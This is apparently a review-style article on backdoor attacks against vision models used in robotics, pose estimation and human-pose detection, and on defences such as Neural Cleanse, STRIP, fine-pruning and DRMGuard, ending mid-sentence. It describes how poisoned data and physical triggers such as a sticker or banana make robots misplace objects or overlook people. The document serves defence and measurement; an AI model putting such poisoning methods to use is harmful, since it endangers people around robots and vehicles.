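# Defences against backdoor attacks in vision models for robotics and 3D perception

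## How backdoors enter a robot's vision and where a defender can act

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern or object. On every other input, the model works normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early and much-copied demonstration with a network that recognised American street signs about as well as one without a backdoor, but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it.

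A backdoor trigger works on almost any image, but only because someone has first tampered with the model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with the better-known adversarial examples, which are small changes that an attacker computes to fool a network on one particular image. Such a change fails on other images but requires no access to the model's training.

Most of the early defences protect image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A robot that handles objects usually needs to know where an object is and which way it faces. Those are continuous numbers, and a model that outputs them is called a regression model. Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied several well-known classifier defences to regression models and report in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks* that they were ineffective.

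### A bin, a bracket and a sticker

A robot arm might move loose metal brackets from a bin to a conveyor, using a camera above the bin and software that locates each bracket. An attacker could train that software to report every position four centimetres too far left whenever a yellow sticker is on the rim of the bin. The sticker is the trigger. The robot picks normally until someone puts the sticker there, and then the gripper closes on air or hits a neighbouring part.

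This is an offset backdoor, which adds a set amount to the correct output, so the reported position still moves when the bracket moves. The attacker could instead have chosen a fixed-target backdoor, which reports the same position whenever the sticker is in view, wherever the bracket is. The difference matters for defence because an output that never changes is suspicious, and several of the methods below search for such outputs.

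The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. If the bracket system learned from 10,000 images and the attacker put stickers and false positions into 100 of them, the rate is 1%. The rate can be very low. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) needed 250 altered images to make a network misclassify about 90% of triggered images. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 for each of ten labels, so the altered images made up 0.5% of the whole set but 5% of the images under the target label. A quoted percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to the whole set or to one label.

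Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. An attacker has good reason to keep it high because buyers check it. The backdoored networks of Tran and colleagues scored 92–93%, the same as a network trained on unpoisoned data.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor has its intended effect, so that effect has to be defined for each attack. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses two definitions, and the same rate means something different under each. Its face-recognition backdoor is meant to make the network identify anyone wearing certain sunglasses as one chosen person, so ASR is the fraction of triggered images assigned to that person. Its traffic-sign backdoor only has to cause an error of any kind, so ASR is 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs ÷ accuracy on clean signs).

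Neither definition fits the bracket robot, because errors in position are a matter of distance and someone has to decide how large an error counts. Du and colleagues replace ASR with "attack error", the average distance between the model's output on triggered inputs and the vector the attacker wanted, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Their attacks all aim at one fixed vector. For the sticker that shifts positions sideways, the measure would need a separate target vector for each bracket, though this is an inference from their definition and not something they tested.

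### From the camera to the gripper

The bracket robot's vision system has several stages. A camera takes a colour image, or a lidar or depth camera measures a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces in view. An object detector then draws a box around each bracket and attaches a class and a confidence score. A pose estimator uses the region inside one box to compute the bracket's 6DoF pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation, relative to the camera. Some estimators output these numbers directly. Others locate keypoints, marked points on the object such as corners and screw holes, and pass them to PnP (perspective-n-point), a geometric calculation that finds the pose at which those points would appear in the image where the network located them. A grasp planner turns the pose into a movement of the arm.

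An attacker needs to compromise only one of the learned stages. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) attacked the detector in two standard designs, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and produced four effects. In the bin, these would look like a phantom bracket appearing at the trigger, a real bracket vanishing, a part next to the trigger changing class, or every part in the image changing class at once. The last effect needed only one trigger in the top-left corner of the image, so a defender who inspects only the area around each object would miss the trigger.

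At the pose stage, the attacker targets the six pose values themselves, as in 6DAttack, a backdoor attack on 6DoF pose estimators. A false pose can be hard to detect later in the chain. A phantom bracket may look odd in an otherwise empty corner of the bin, but a bracket reported four centimetres from its true position is ordinary input for the grasp planner. Repairing one model also leaves the others unchanged. A clean pose estimator that receives a box around the wrong part will compute an accurate pose for that wrong part. Both points are inferences from how the stages connect, not measured results.

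Some newer robots have no such chain and instead use a single policy that maps camera images directly to movements. A vision-language-action (VLA) model also takes a written instruction. A backdoor in either changes the robot's movements directly, so a defender has no intermediate bounding box or pose to inspect.

### How the backdoor gets in

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out that organisations often train on crowdsourced data or data whose collection they do not control, so a single malicious contributor may be enough. The attacker in Chan and colleagues' work posts an altered dataset online, including boxes and labels, for others to train on, and never touches the training process. The bracket robot could be attacked in the same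 way through the detector's annotated images or the pose estimator's pose labels.

Robot policies learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the arm through a task, and an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only a few of them. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered five demonstrations at a poisoning rate of 0.1, which implies about fifty in total. They tested two tasks on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, using ordinary workshop objects near the edge of the camera's view as triggers. Without the trigger, the robots completed the task in 8 to 10 of 10 runs, depending on the task and arm. With it, they carried out the attacker's behaviour, such as dropping a screw mid-lift, in 8 to 10 of 10 runs. Ten runs per setting is a small sample, but it is enough to show an effect this large.

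An attacker who trains the network himself has more freedom. In the first scenario Gu and colleagues describe, a customer outsources the training to a company, tests the returned network on held-out images, and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A backdoored network passes because the test images do not contain the trigger.

An attacker can also supply a finished model for download. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked at how this might work in the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular repository of 39 pretrained networks. Its index was a wiki, so an attacker could add a model or redirect an existing link. Each listing was supposed to include a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but 22 had none. One popular model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. These details are surely out of date, but Gu and colleagues' advice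 to use digital signatures and trusted sources applies to any repository.

Adapting a downloaded model to one's own task does not always remove a backdoor. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short period of further training on new data. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored American sign network, kept its image-processing layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network adapted from a clean model. When they multiplied the input weights of the neurons behind the backdoor by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger. The attacker could no longer control which wrong answer the network gave but could still cause many errors. Chan and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a detector on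 a different clean dataset left its backdoor in place.

### Where a defender can step in

A defender can look for poisoned training data, examine or repair the trained model, check each live input, or check the model's output before the robot arm moves. The available options depend mostly on what the defender can access.

To check the training data, a defender needs the data itself and enough computing time to train a model on it at least once, because the poison usually shows up in a trained network's internal features and not in the raw pixels. When Tran and colleagues tried their method on raw images, the signal was too weak. A factory can run this check if it photographed its own brackets or bought the photographs, but not if it downloaded a finished pose estimator.

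Repair means changing the finished model to remove a backdoor. It requires access to the model's weights and normally a set of clean samples with labels the defender trusts. This set can be small for classifiers. Wu and Wang (2021) used 500 images in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. Even a few hundred samples take more work to collect for a pose estimator, because each needs an accurately measured pose rather than a class name.

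Checks on live input can work without access to the model's weights, and they catch the trigger when it appears. The defender can reject the frame or purify it, which means altering the image to disable the trigger before the model uses it. Either way, the check adds time to every frame. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured 6.125 milliseconds for the check on top of 4.63 milliseconds for classification. That total fits within the roughly 33 milliseconds per frame of a 30-frames-a-second camera, but they used images of 32 by 32 pixels, and a robot's images are far larger. Du and colleagues set input checks aside for time-critical tasks because of the added time. Zhang and colleagues tested their own input-cleaning step on a robot with a small on-board computer, which completed 29 task cycles in ten minutes with the step and 32 without it. On a desktop graphics card, the difference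 disappeared.

The last place a defender can act is the output. A check there needs neither the model's weights nor any idea of what the trigger looks like, but it needs independent knowledge of what a correct output would be. Industrial arms already have monitors for joint limits, torque and collisions. Zhang and colleagues explain that these are not enough, because a robot can drop a workpiece smoothly, or insert a battery the wrong way round, without exceeding any physical limit. Similarly, when the bracket robot reaches four centimetres to the left, the movement is safe for the arm. Only a comparison with the scene, such as a depth reading that shows no bracket at the reported place, would reveal the error.

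### Six defences that came from image classification

Later work on detectors, point clouds and robots keeps adapting a handful of methods published between 2018 and 2021. These methods all come from image classification and depend on class labels at some step.

Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, looks for poisoned images in the training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect set, records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, groups them by label and splits each group into two clusters. Within the target label, the network responds to different features in poisoned and clean images (a stop sign with a sticker rather than a speed-limit sign), so the poisoned images form their own cluster, usually the smaller one. The method needs no trusted data, but it assumes that the poisoned samples share one discrete label with a larger number of clean ones.

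The spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues also relies on poisoned images forming a small mislabelled group inside a class. For each label, the defender takes the feature vectors R(x) of its images, subtracts their mean R̄, finds the direction v along which they vary most, and gives each image the score ((R(x) − R̄)·v)². The defender then removes the highest-scoring images and retrains. Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the two groups when the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² bounds the variance within each group. The required distance grows as the poison gets rarer, and at ε = 5% the squared distance must be at least 120σ². This condition can fail badly. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), an attack whose poisoned images carry plausible labels, the method flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that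 included 100 poisoned ones. In most of the tested class pairs it caught none of the 100, even though the defender was told which class to search. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the technique, applying it one class at a time.

Fine-pruning, from Liu and colleagues, repairs a trained model. The defender runs clean images through it, removes the least active neurons until clean accuracy starts to fall, then fine-tunes on clean data. The fine-tuning is needed because pruning alone cut ASR from 99% to 0% for faces but only from 98% to 35% for traffic signs, and an attacker who knew about pruning could defeat it by putting clean and backdoor behaviour in the same neurons. Labels play a less direct role here than elsewhere, but the defender still uses classification accuracy to decide when to stop pruning and assumes that a removable set of neurons can force the wrong label.

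Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, tests whether a trained model has a backdoor. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign that label to images of all other classes, a process called trigger reconstruction. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and the patch approximates the trigger. The method assumes that there are few enough labels to search one by one and that most have no backdoor, so they can serve as the comparison.

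STRIP checks live inputs by blending each incoming image with random clean ones and measuring how much the predicted class varies, using entropy. Predictions vary widely for a normal image but stay on the attacker's class if the image contains a trigger. The defence therefore assumes that one trigger sends any input to one label. Gao and colleagues concede that a trigger which works only on certain source classes may evade detection, and they exclude that case from their threat model.

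Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) is the most recent of the six. Wu and Wang perturbed networks' neurons to maximise classification error on clean images. They found that backdoored networks failed sooner than clean ones, and that most of their errors fell on the attacker's target label even without the trigger. ANP prunes the neurons most sensitive to this perturbation. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced average ASR from about 98% to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The method assumes that the perturbation causes errors concentrated in one class.

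Some of these defences do not apply directly to models that output a pose. Neural Cleanse cannot test each possible target in turn, because there are infinitely many poses. Activation clustering and spectral signatures have no class labels to group the training images by, though a defender could try grouping them into ranges of similar poses.

Du and colleagues identify a less visible problem with using pruning methods on regression models. A classifier ends with an "arg max", which picks the label with the highest score, so a few neurons can determine the output by raising one label above the rest, whatever the other neurons contribute. A regression model instead outputs a weighted sum of all the features in its last layer, so every neuron contributes to the wrong answer, and there may be no small group of responsible neurons to remove.

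### Two ways to score a defence

The first score measures detection, using two error rates. Gao and colleagues call them the false acceptance rate, the share of triggered inputs that the defence lets through, and the false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs that it flags. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. The defender normally has no triggered examples to tune on, so Gao and colleagues use only clean images and set the threshold so that a chosen fraction of them, say 1%, would be flagged. At that setting, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or on a set of German traffic signs, but it missed 1.85% for one trigger on handwritten digits.

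False alarms deserve more attention in robotics than they tend to get. If the bracket robot makes 600 picks an hour and checks one frame for each, a 1% false rejection rate stops it needlessly six times an hour. Methods that test a whole model, such as Neural Cleanse, can also miss backdoors or raise false alarms, but a false alarm there means discarding a good model once rather than stopping a production line repeatedly.

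Detection lets the robot stop, while recovery means it gets the right answer even with the trigger in view. A falling ASR does not establish recovery. Under the first of Liu and colleagues' definitions, an attack counts as defeated even if the repaired network identifies a triggered face as someone who is neither the real person nor the attacker's target. Similarly, if ASR counts only the attacker's offset, it would be zero for a bracket robot that reached four centimetres too far left before repair and now reaches two centimetres too far right.

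Zhang and colleagues record separately whether the attack succeeds and whether the robot completes its task. In their sorting task, they fine-tuned the backdoored policy at three settings and ran it five times at each with the trigger present. The attacker's behaviour appeared in 4, 4 and 3 of the five runs. The robot never completed its task, so in two runs at the last setting both the attack and the robot failed. For their input-cleaning defence, they report five recovered runs out of five, but the same row of results also lists one attacked run out of five. These figures cannot both describe the same five runs, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

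## Backdoors in pose estimators and how their success is measured

A pose estimator can arrive at its six numbers by way of keypoints or directly. PVNet takes the keypoint route. It receives a colour image, and for every pixel p on the visible part of the object and every keypoint k, its network outputs an arrow of length one that points from p to C_k, the place in the image where the keypoint should be:

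v_k(p) = (C_k − p) / ‖C_k − p‖

Each arrow counts as a vote. A procedure called RANSAC repeatedly picks a few arrows at random, finds where they cross, and keeps the crossing that most of the other arrows support. PVNet can therefore locate the corner of a bracket even when another bracket covers it. PnP does the rest. A point P on the object's 3D model appears at pixel (u, v) according to

Z·(u, v, 1)ᵀ = K·(R·P + T)

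where R is the object's rotation, T its position, K a matrix that describes the camera, and Z the point's depth in front of it. PnP solves this for R and T. It has no trained weights, so a backdoor in PVNet has to sit in the network that casts the votes.

DenseFusion and PoseDiffusion predict the pose directly, without intermediate keypoints that a defender could inspect. DenseFusion extracts colour features from a colour image and shape features from a depth image, joins them pixel by pixel, predicts a pose and then refines it over several rounds. PoseDiffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by image features, until a pose remains.

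### An everyday object as the trigger

In *6DAttack*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in all three. They describe it as the first backdoor attack on 6DoF pose estimation. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

Their attacker alters part of a training set and puts the set, or a model trained on it, online for others to use. In each altered sample, the attacker inserts a rendered 3D object into the colour image, changes the depth map to match, and shifts the pose label. Two of the triggers, a mouse and a Rubik's cube, are purpose-made 3D models, and the other two, a banana and a toy, are real objects taken from the datasets. Each trigger has its own shape and pose, so it looks right from any viewpoint. Guo and colleagues chose such triggers because, they argue, the many processing stages in a 6DoF model tend to distort a simple pixel pattern. For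 the bracket robot, the trigger would be a banana on the rim of the bin instead of a yellow sticker, and few people would find it suspicious.

The experiments used three public datasets. LINEMOD has 15,783 frames of 13 household objects, and YCB-Video has 133,827 frames of 21 objects in cluttered scenes. The third, CO3D, is a far larger collection of videos, but the experiments used only its videos of apples. CO3D records the camera's pose rather than the object's, but the two give the same information when the object stays still.

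They tested poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which are high. If the rate refers to the whole YCB-Video training split, even 5% means more than 5,000 altered frames. They report no results below 5% and no trials with a physical trigger in front of a robot.

### When a pose counts as wrong

Guo and colleagues judge a pose by three measures. The first is ADD, which places every point x of the object's 3D model twice, once with the predicted rotation R̂ and position t̂ and once with the true R and t. It then averages the distance between the two placements over all m points:

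ADD = (1/m) Σ ‖(R̂x + t̂) − (Rx + t)‖

A pose passes if its ADD is below 0.1D, where D is the object's diameter.

Another measure treats position and orientation separately. The translation error is ‖t̂ − t‖, and the rotation error is

arccos((Tr(R̂Rᵀ) − 1) / 2)

Here R̂Rᵀ is the rotation that turns the true orientation into the predicted one, and Tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a rotation by an angle θ, this sum is 1 + 2cos θ, so the formula recovers θ. A predicted pose passes if its position is within 5 cm of the true position and its orientation is within 5 degrees of the true orientation.

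Finally, the 2D projection error is the average distance in pixels between where the object's points appear in the image and where the predicted pose would put them. The limit is 5 pixels.

The two measures can give very different results. For a can from LINEMOD, an unpoisoned PVNet was within 5 pixels on 98.74% of clean images but within the ADD limit on only 54.39%. Errors in estimated depth are a likely reason, although Guo and colleagues do not discuss this. If a point 10 cm off centre and one metre from the camera appears 60 pixels from the middle of the image, moving the object 2.5 cm further away shifts that point to about 58.5 pixels. For an object 20 cm across, a depth error of that size exceeds the ADD limit of 2 cm but changes the image by only a pixel or two.

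When calculating ASR, Guo and colleagues count a triggered image as a successful attack only if the ADD is above 0.1D, the translation error above 5 cm, the rotation error above 5 degrees and the projection error above 5 pixels, all measured relative to the true pose.

This definition is so demanding that it excludes errors that matter to a robot. Suppose the bracket is 20 cm across and the backdoor rotates its reported pose by 6 degrees. A point 10 cm from the axis moves by 2 × 10 × sin 3°, or about 1 cm. If no point is further from the axis, the ADD is at most about 1 cm, well under the 2 cm limit, so the attack does not count. A gripper closing on a thin edge could still miss it.

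A backdoor that shifts the position and leaves the orientation alone never counts as a success either, because its rotation error is zero. A backdoor that made the bracket robot reach four centimetres too far left would have an ASR of 0%, and so would one that made it reach half a metre too far. These examples follow from the definition and are not results from the paper. Under this rule, the ASR could be zero with a defence in place while the robot still missed every part.

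### Certain failure, uneven control

By contrast, a high ASR is strong evidence under such a strict rule. Guo and colleagues report an ASR of 100% in all 26 of their poisoned settings. When the trigger was visible, every prediction fell outside all four limits, even at a 5% poisoning rate.

A separate measure of how closely the attacker controlled the wrong pose applied the same limits to the distance between that pose and the one the attacker wanted. The table gives the ADD results for most of the combinations.

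| Model, object and trigger | Correct on clean images, no poisoning | Correct on clean images, 15% poisoning | On the attacker's target, 5% poisoning | On the attacker's target, 15% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion, cracker box, mouse | 100.00% | 99.86% | 56.23% | 97.70% |
| DenseFusion, pitcher base, banana | 99.85% | 99.85% | 66.22% | 95.44% |
| PoseDiffusion, apple, Rubik's cube | 71.79% | 71.52% | 70.79% | 71.29% |
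| PVNet, can, mouse | 54.39% | 17.99% | 8.37% | 15.48% |
| PVNet, cat, mouse | 38.13% | 36.82% | 3.67% | 9.20% |
| PVNet, cracker box, Rubik's cube | 53.92% | 46.61% | 29.75% | 34.25% |

DenseFusion gave the attacker the most control, with 97.70% of triggered cracker boxes on target by the ADD metric at a 15% poisoning rate. (The paper's text gives 97% at a 10% rate, but the table entry is 92.82%.) Even at the peak, only 53.66% of predictions were within both 5 cm and 5 degrees of the target, so the attacker's control was less precise than the ADD figure suggests.

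PVNet was much harder to steer. The attack's best result on it in any setting was 37.50%, for the cracker box at a 20% poisoning rate. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak overall accuracy, since an attacker cannot steer a model more precisely than the model can estimate poses. This explanation fits PoseDiffusion, which hits the attacker's target about as often as it hits the true pose on clean images. It does not fully explain PVNet's results. At 5% poisoning, PVNet was correct on 53.97% of clean images of the can but hit the attacker's target on only 8.37% of triggered ones. Small keypoint errors may also grow into larger pose errors in PnP, though this is an inference. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their simple shift distorts the object's projection and can affect the predictions.

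When the attack misses its target, the model may output another wrong pose or no valid pose. Having no valid pose is the least harmful outcome, because the robot can stop. The attack success rate (ASR) is 100% throughout, so it doesn't distinguish between outputting no valid pose and outputting the pose the attacker chose.

The backdoor also sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images enough that any buyer who tested the model would notice. At 15% poisoning, PVNet's accuracy on clean images of the can fell from 54.39% to 17.99%. Some changes in accuracy are hard to interpret. With a toy as the trigger, 5% poisoning apparently raised clean accuracy on the cat from 38.13% to 56.48%. Poisoned labels are unlikely to improve a model by that much, so part of the variation probably comes from differences between training runs, and Guo and colleagues give only one figure per setting.

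A strange object or background can also disturb a pose estimate when there is no backdoor. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) disrupts camera pose estimation using only radially symmetric textures in the background. Any test of a backdoor therefore needs a control that exposes a clean model to the same trigger. Guo and colleagues report an ASR of 0% for every unpoisoned model. Taken at face value, this means that the trigger object alone never pushed a clean model past all four limits.

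The banana trigger may still have done some harm, because the success measure would not register a pose that was 10 cm off but correctly oriented. The paper does not report how often the clean model got the pose right with the trigger in view. A defender would want that number, because a repaired model can hardly be held to a higher standard than a clean model under the same conditions.

### Error from the truth and error from the target

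A repaired pose estimator can miss the attacker's target and still be wrong. For example, a robot handling a bracket may end up too far right instead of too far left. When Guo and colleagues retrained a backdoored model on clean data, its predictions moved away from the attacker's target, but the attack success rate (ASR) did not change. Measuring only the distance between the predictions and the target would have made this defence look useful.

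Measuring only the error from the true pose doesn't show whether a wrong pose is random or the one the attacker chose. Random errors ruin parts and stop the production line, but an attacker who still controls the pose can send the arm to a particular place, such as a fixture it should never touch. Reporting the error from both the true pose and the attacker's target pose shows whether a repair has restored the task, only broken the attacker's control, or done neither.

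Pass rates alone can be ambiguous when the attacker's target is close to the true pose. If the two are 3 cm apart and the error limit is 2 cm, a predicted pose halfway between them is 1.5 cm from each and counts as both correct and successfully attacked. Reporting the errors in centimetres and degrees avoids this. It requires no new experiments, since the data used to compute the error from either the true pose or the target can also be used to compute the other.

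### Fixed targets and offsets

Two short formulas make the difference between fixed-target and offset backdoors exact. Write f(x) for the model's output on a clean image x, and x′ for the same image with the trigger. A fixed-target backdoor gives

f(x′) = y*

for every scene, where y* is the pose the attacker chose. An offset backdoor that shifts the position gives

f(x′) = f(x) + δ

where δ is the attacker's shift. (For orientation, the attacker multiplies by an extra rotation instead of adding.) If the bracket moves around the bin while the trigger stays in view, the fixed-target output does not move at all, which is easy to notice. The offset output moves exactly as much as the bracket does, so a defender who checks only how much the output varies will find nothing wrong.

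Guo and colleagues describe an offset backdoor. They say they want a model that outputs poses with specific offsets, and they make the poisoned labels by applying an offset to the true pose. They are most explicit about PVNet, where they shift the keypoints by a fixed amount. For DenseFusion and PoseDiffusion, they write that the trigger must correspond to "a consistent or fixed pose transformation". This most likely means that every true pose undergoes the same change, which would make these offset backdoors too, but the wording is slightly ambiguous.

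They also do not specify the size of the shift or whether it follows the camera's axes or the object's. The choice of axes would matter to a defender. A four-centimetre shift to the camera's left is the same in every frame, so comparing the output with a trusted measurement would reveal a constant error. If the shift runs along the bracket's long side, its direction in the camera's view changes whenever the bracket turns, and the errors may average out to nearly zero over a bin of jumbled parts. This is an inference from the geometry.

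Much of the evidence on backdoored regression models comes from tests with fixed targets. Du and colleagues used such targets to test DRMGuard, their detector for these models, so its results may not carry over to the backdoors in *6DAttack*.

Work on 3D reconstruction also points to backdoors whose output depends on the scene. *GhostSplat* (2026) describes a backdoor in networks that turn a few photographs into a complete 3D scene. The altered scene has to fit the input and look right from every viewpoint, so the backdoor cannot simply retrieve a stored image. In a matched comparison, the attack succeeded with a target that was consistent between views but failed with an otherwise identical target that was inconsistent. Although the attack does not target pose, this result suggests that geometry limits what an attacker can teach this kind of model.

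### Head pose and the problem of a lucky hit

Fixed targets complicate measurement because some inputs already match the target. *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models* (Gulyás, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes an attack on a network that outputs the three angles of a person's head. The trigger was a brightness pattern spread over the whole image, and the target was a face looking straight ahead. Gulyás counted the attack as successful if all three predicted angles were within 10 degrees of zero.

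In that dataset, 27.26% of the images show such a face anyway, so an accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of roughly 27%. One model had an ASR of 28.38% when the test trigger was much fainter than the training trigger, but this figure overstates the attack's success. When Gulyás looked only at faces turned away from the camera, the trigger flipped just 3.94% of them to a forward pose.

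Gulyás calls this second figure the poisoned misclassification rate. It counts images whose true pose is outside the target range and whose predicted pose moves into the range when the trigger appears. The two figures can differ greatly even for a strong attack. Another model, tested with a range of 15 degrees, had an ASR of 85.97% but a poisoned misclassification rate of 63.67%.

A backdoor can also succeed more often when the trigger is stronger at test time than in training. A model trained with a faint pattern flipped 21.32% of the turned-away faces when tested with the same pattern and 76.38% when the pattern was three and a half times stronger. A defender searching the training images may therefore be looking for a much fainter trigger than the one the attacker later puts in front of the camera.

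The attacks' effect on clean accuracy is less clear. The unpoisoned model had an average error of 2.74 degrees, and the backdoored models were typically off by around 6 degrees on clean images. However, Gulyás tested the unpoisoned model on a random selection of images and the backdoored ones on whole folders held out from training. The second test is probably harder, so the poisoning may not have caused the difference.

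Gaze estimators, which predict where a person is looking, can also be backdoored. *SecureGaze* (2025) demonstrates this with both digital and physical triggers, and agrees with Du and colleagues that defences designed for classifiers do not carry over directly.

### Making people disappear

*Invisibility Cloak* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) attacks models that locate a person's joints in an image. A robot or self-driving car can use such a model to detect people and predict what they will do. If the attack made the model output a different human pose, the robot or car would still detect a person, so the attackers need a fixed target output that represents no one.

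The researchers tried three target outputs. The first puts all the joints on a single point. The second is for models that output heatmaps, which score each pixel by how likely it is to contain a particular joint, and it sets all those scores to zero. The third is an average skeleton. A pose model outputs a skeleton even for a landscape with no people in it, and these skeletons resemble one another, so the attacker averages them. A model might produce such a skeleton without a backdoor, so it is less conspicuous than a single point.

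The attack needed only 100 altered images, or 0.08% of the training set of COCO, a standard collection of photographs. Adding more altered images made little difference. The trigger was a red square that covered about 0.4% of the image. All four poisoned models performed about as well on clean images as unpoisoned ones.

Their "attack success rate" is the usual accuracy score for human pose, computed on triggered images with the attacker's labels in place of the real joints, whereas the other rates given so far are shares of images. On COCO, the score is average precision, which combines results at ten levels of strictness. An unpoisoned DeepPose, the oldest of the four models, scores only 50.1% on ordinary images. An "attack success rate" of 50% for DeepPose would therefore mean that it reproduces the attacker's labels about as accurately as it finds real joints, not that half the attacks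 fail. With the landscape target, the attack score was higher than the clean score. Zhang, Fan and colleagues suggest dividing one score by the other when comparing models.

Whether the system ignores the person depends on how its other components handle the pose estimator's output. They could easily discard a single dot, but the landscape target is still a complete, though oddly proportioned, skeleton. The attack was not tested on a car or robot, so some systems might still brake for the skeleton.

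They tried six defences and show the results as charts:

- Filtering suspicious images out of the training data and retraining from scratch weakened the attack only slightly, because a few remaining poisoned images were enough.
- STRIP, adapted to measure how much the predicted pose varies, also did little. Zhang, Fan and colleagues think that the blended images covered the small trigger.
- Two purification methods weakened the attack but also lowered accuracy on clean images. One was a learned filter, and the other was Februus, which removes suspected triggers from an image and fills in the gap.
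- Fine-pruning reduced the attack substantially and preserved clean accuracy.
- Neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes one copy of the model on clean data and uses it to guide the repair of another, also greatly reduced the attack without removing it.

The last two results are more encouraging than what Du and colleagues found when they applied classifier defences to regression models. This may be partly because some of the human-pose models output heatmaps, and scoring every pixel is closer to classification than predicting a coordinate is. Heatmaps cannot fully explain the difference, though, because the same tests included DeepPose, which predicts coordinates directly.

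Zhang, Fan and colleagues measured how closely the repaired models followed the attacker's labels on triggered images, but not how accurately they located the real joints. The repairs weakened the attack, but it is unknown whether the models detected the people in those images again.

The paper also suggests, but does not test, running an ordinary object detector first to check for a person. If the detector finds one but the pose model puts every joint on one spot, something is wrong. The extra model adds computing time, and an attacker could plant a backdoor in the detector too.

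## Detecting a backdoored model by reconstructing its trigger

A factory that has downloaded a trained pose estimator has no training data to inspect, but it can run as many images through the model as it likes. That is enough for trigger reconstruction, which searches for a small image change that activates a hidden backdoor.

### Why Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels

Neural Cleanse runs this search once per label and flags any label with an unusually small trigger. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) identifies unusually small triggers using the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the trigger sizes from their median. For some labels, the search fails to find a small trigger and returns an abnormally large one, which can cause a false alarm.

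The search also takes longer when a model has more labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a face-recognition model with 1,286 labels, for which the search took 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in total.

A pose has no labels, but a defender could divide the possible poses into bins and treat each bin as a label. Ten bins for each of the six pose numbers make a million combinations. At 14.6 seconds each, the search would take about 169 days, and the bins would still be coarse. *SecureGaze* mentions binning as a possible workaround, noting that it trades computing time against accuracy. Comparing labels would probably also work less well, because the bins next to the attacker's target would be almost as easy to reach as the target, so no single bin would stand out.

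Another option is to let the search choose the target. Du and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to regression models in this way, by minimising

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(y, f(A(xᵢ, m, Δ))) + λ|m|

over the mask m, the pattern Δ and the target y together. A pastes the pattern onto the clean image xᵢ wherever the mask allows, f is the suspect model, and ℓ measures how far its output is from y. The second term keeps the mask small. This removes the need for a list of labels, but it detected backdoors poorly.

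### How DRMGuard searches without a target

A fixed-target backdoor makes a model give the same output for every triggered image. DRMGuard, the detector that Du and colleagues built for regression models, therefore searches for a change to the images that makes the outputs agree, whatever the value.

A generator makes the changes. This is a small network G that takes a clean image and returns an altered one. Because it can alter each image differently, it can imitate triggers that vary from image to image as well as a fixed sticker. The defender first trains it for 5,000 steps on clean images, then for another 2,000 steps to minimise the loss

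L = (λ₁/d) Σⱼ Varᵢ[fⱼ(xᵢ′)] + (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖₁ + λ₂·r

where xᵢ′ is the altered version of xᵢ, and fⱼ is the j-th of the model's d output numbers.

The first term is the variance of the outputs across the altered images, which falls to zero when all the outputs are the same. The second term is the size of the change summed over all pixels, which stops the generator from replacing the whole image. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms.

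The third term, r, concerns the model's internal features. Most regression networks turn an image into a long feature vector h, from which a final layer computes each output as

wⱼ·h + bⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ ‖h‖ cos αⱼ + bⱼ

Here αⱼ is the angle between the features h and the layer's weights wⱼ. The weights and the constant bⱼ are the same for every image, so only the length of h and its angles can vary. Du and colleagues measured both in models with four kinds of backdoor, on one gaze dataset and one head-pose dataset. With the trigger present, the variance of the angles was between 0.02% and 8% of its usual value. The length was a less reliable sign, because for three of the four attacks on the gaze data it varied almost as much as usual or more. In those models the angles were close to 90 degrees, where the cosine is near zero and the length hardly affects the output.

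DRMGuard therefore uses the angles alone:

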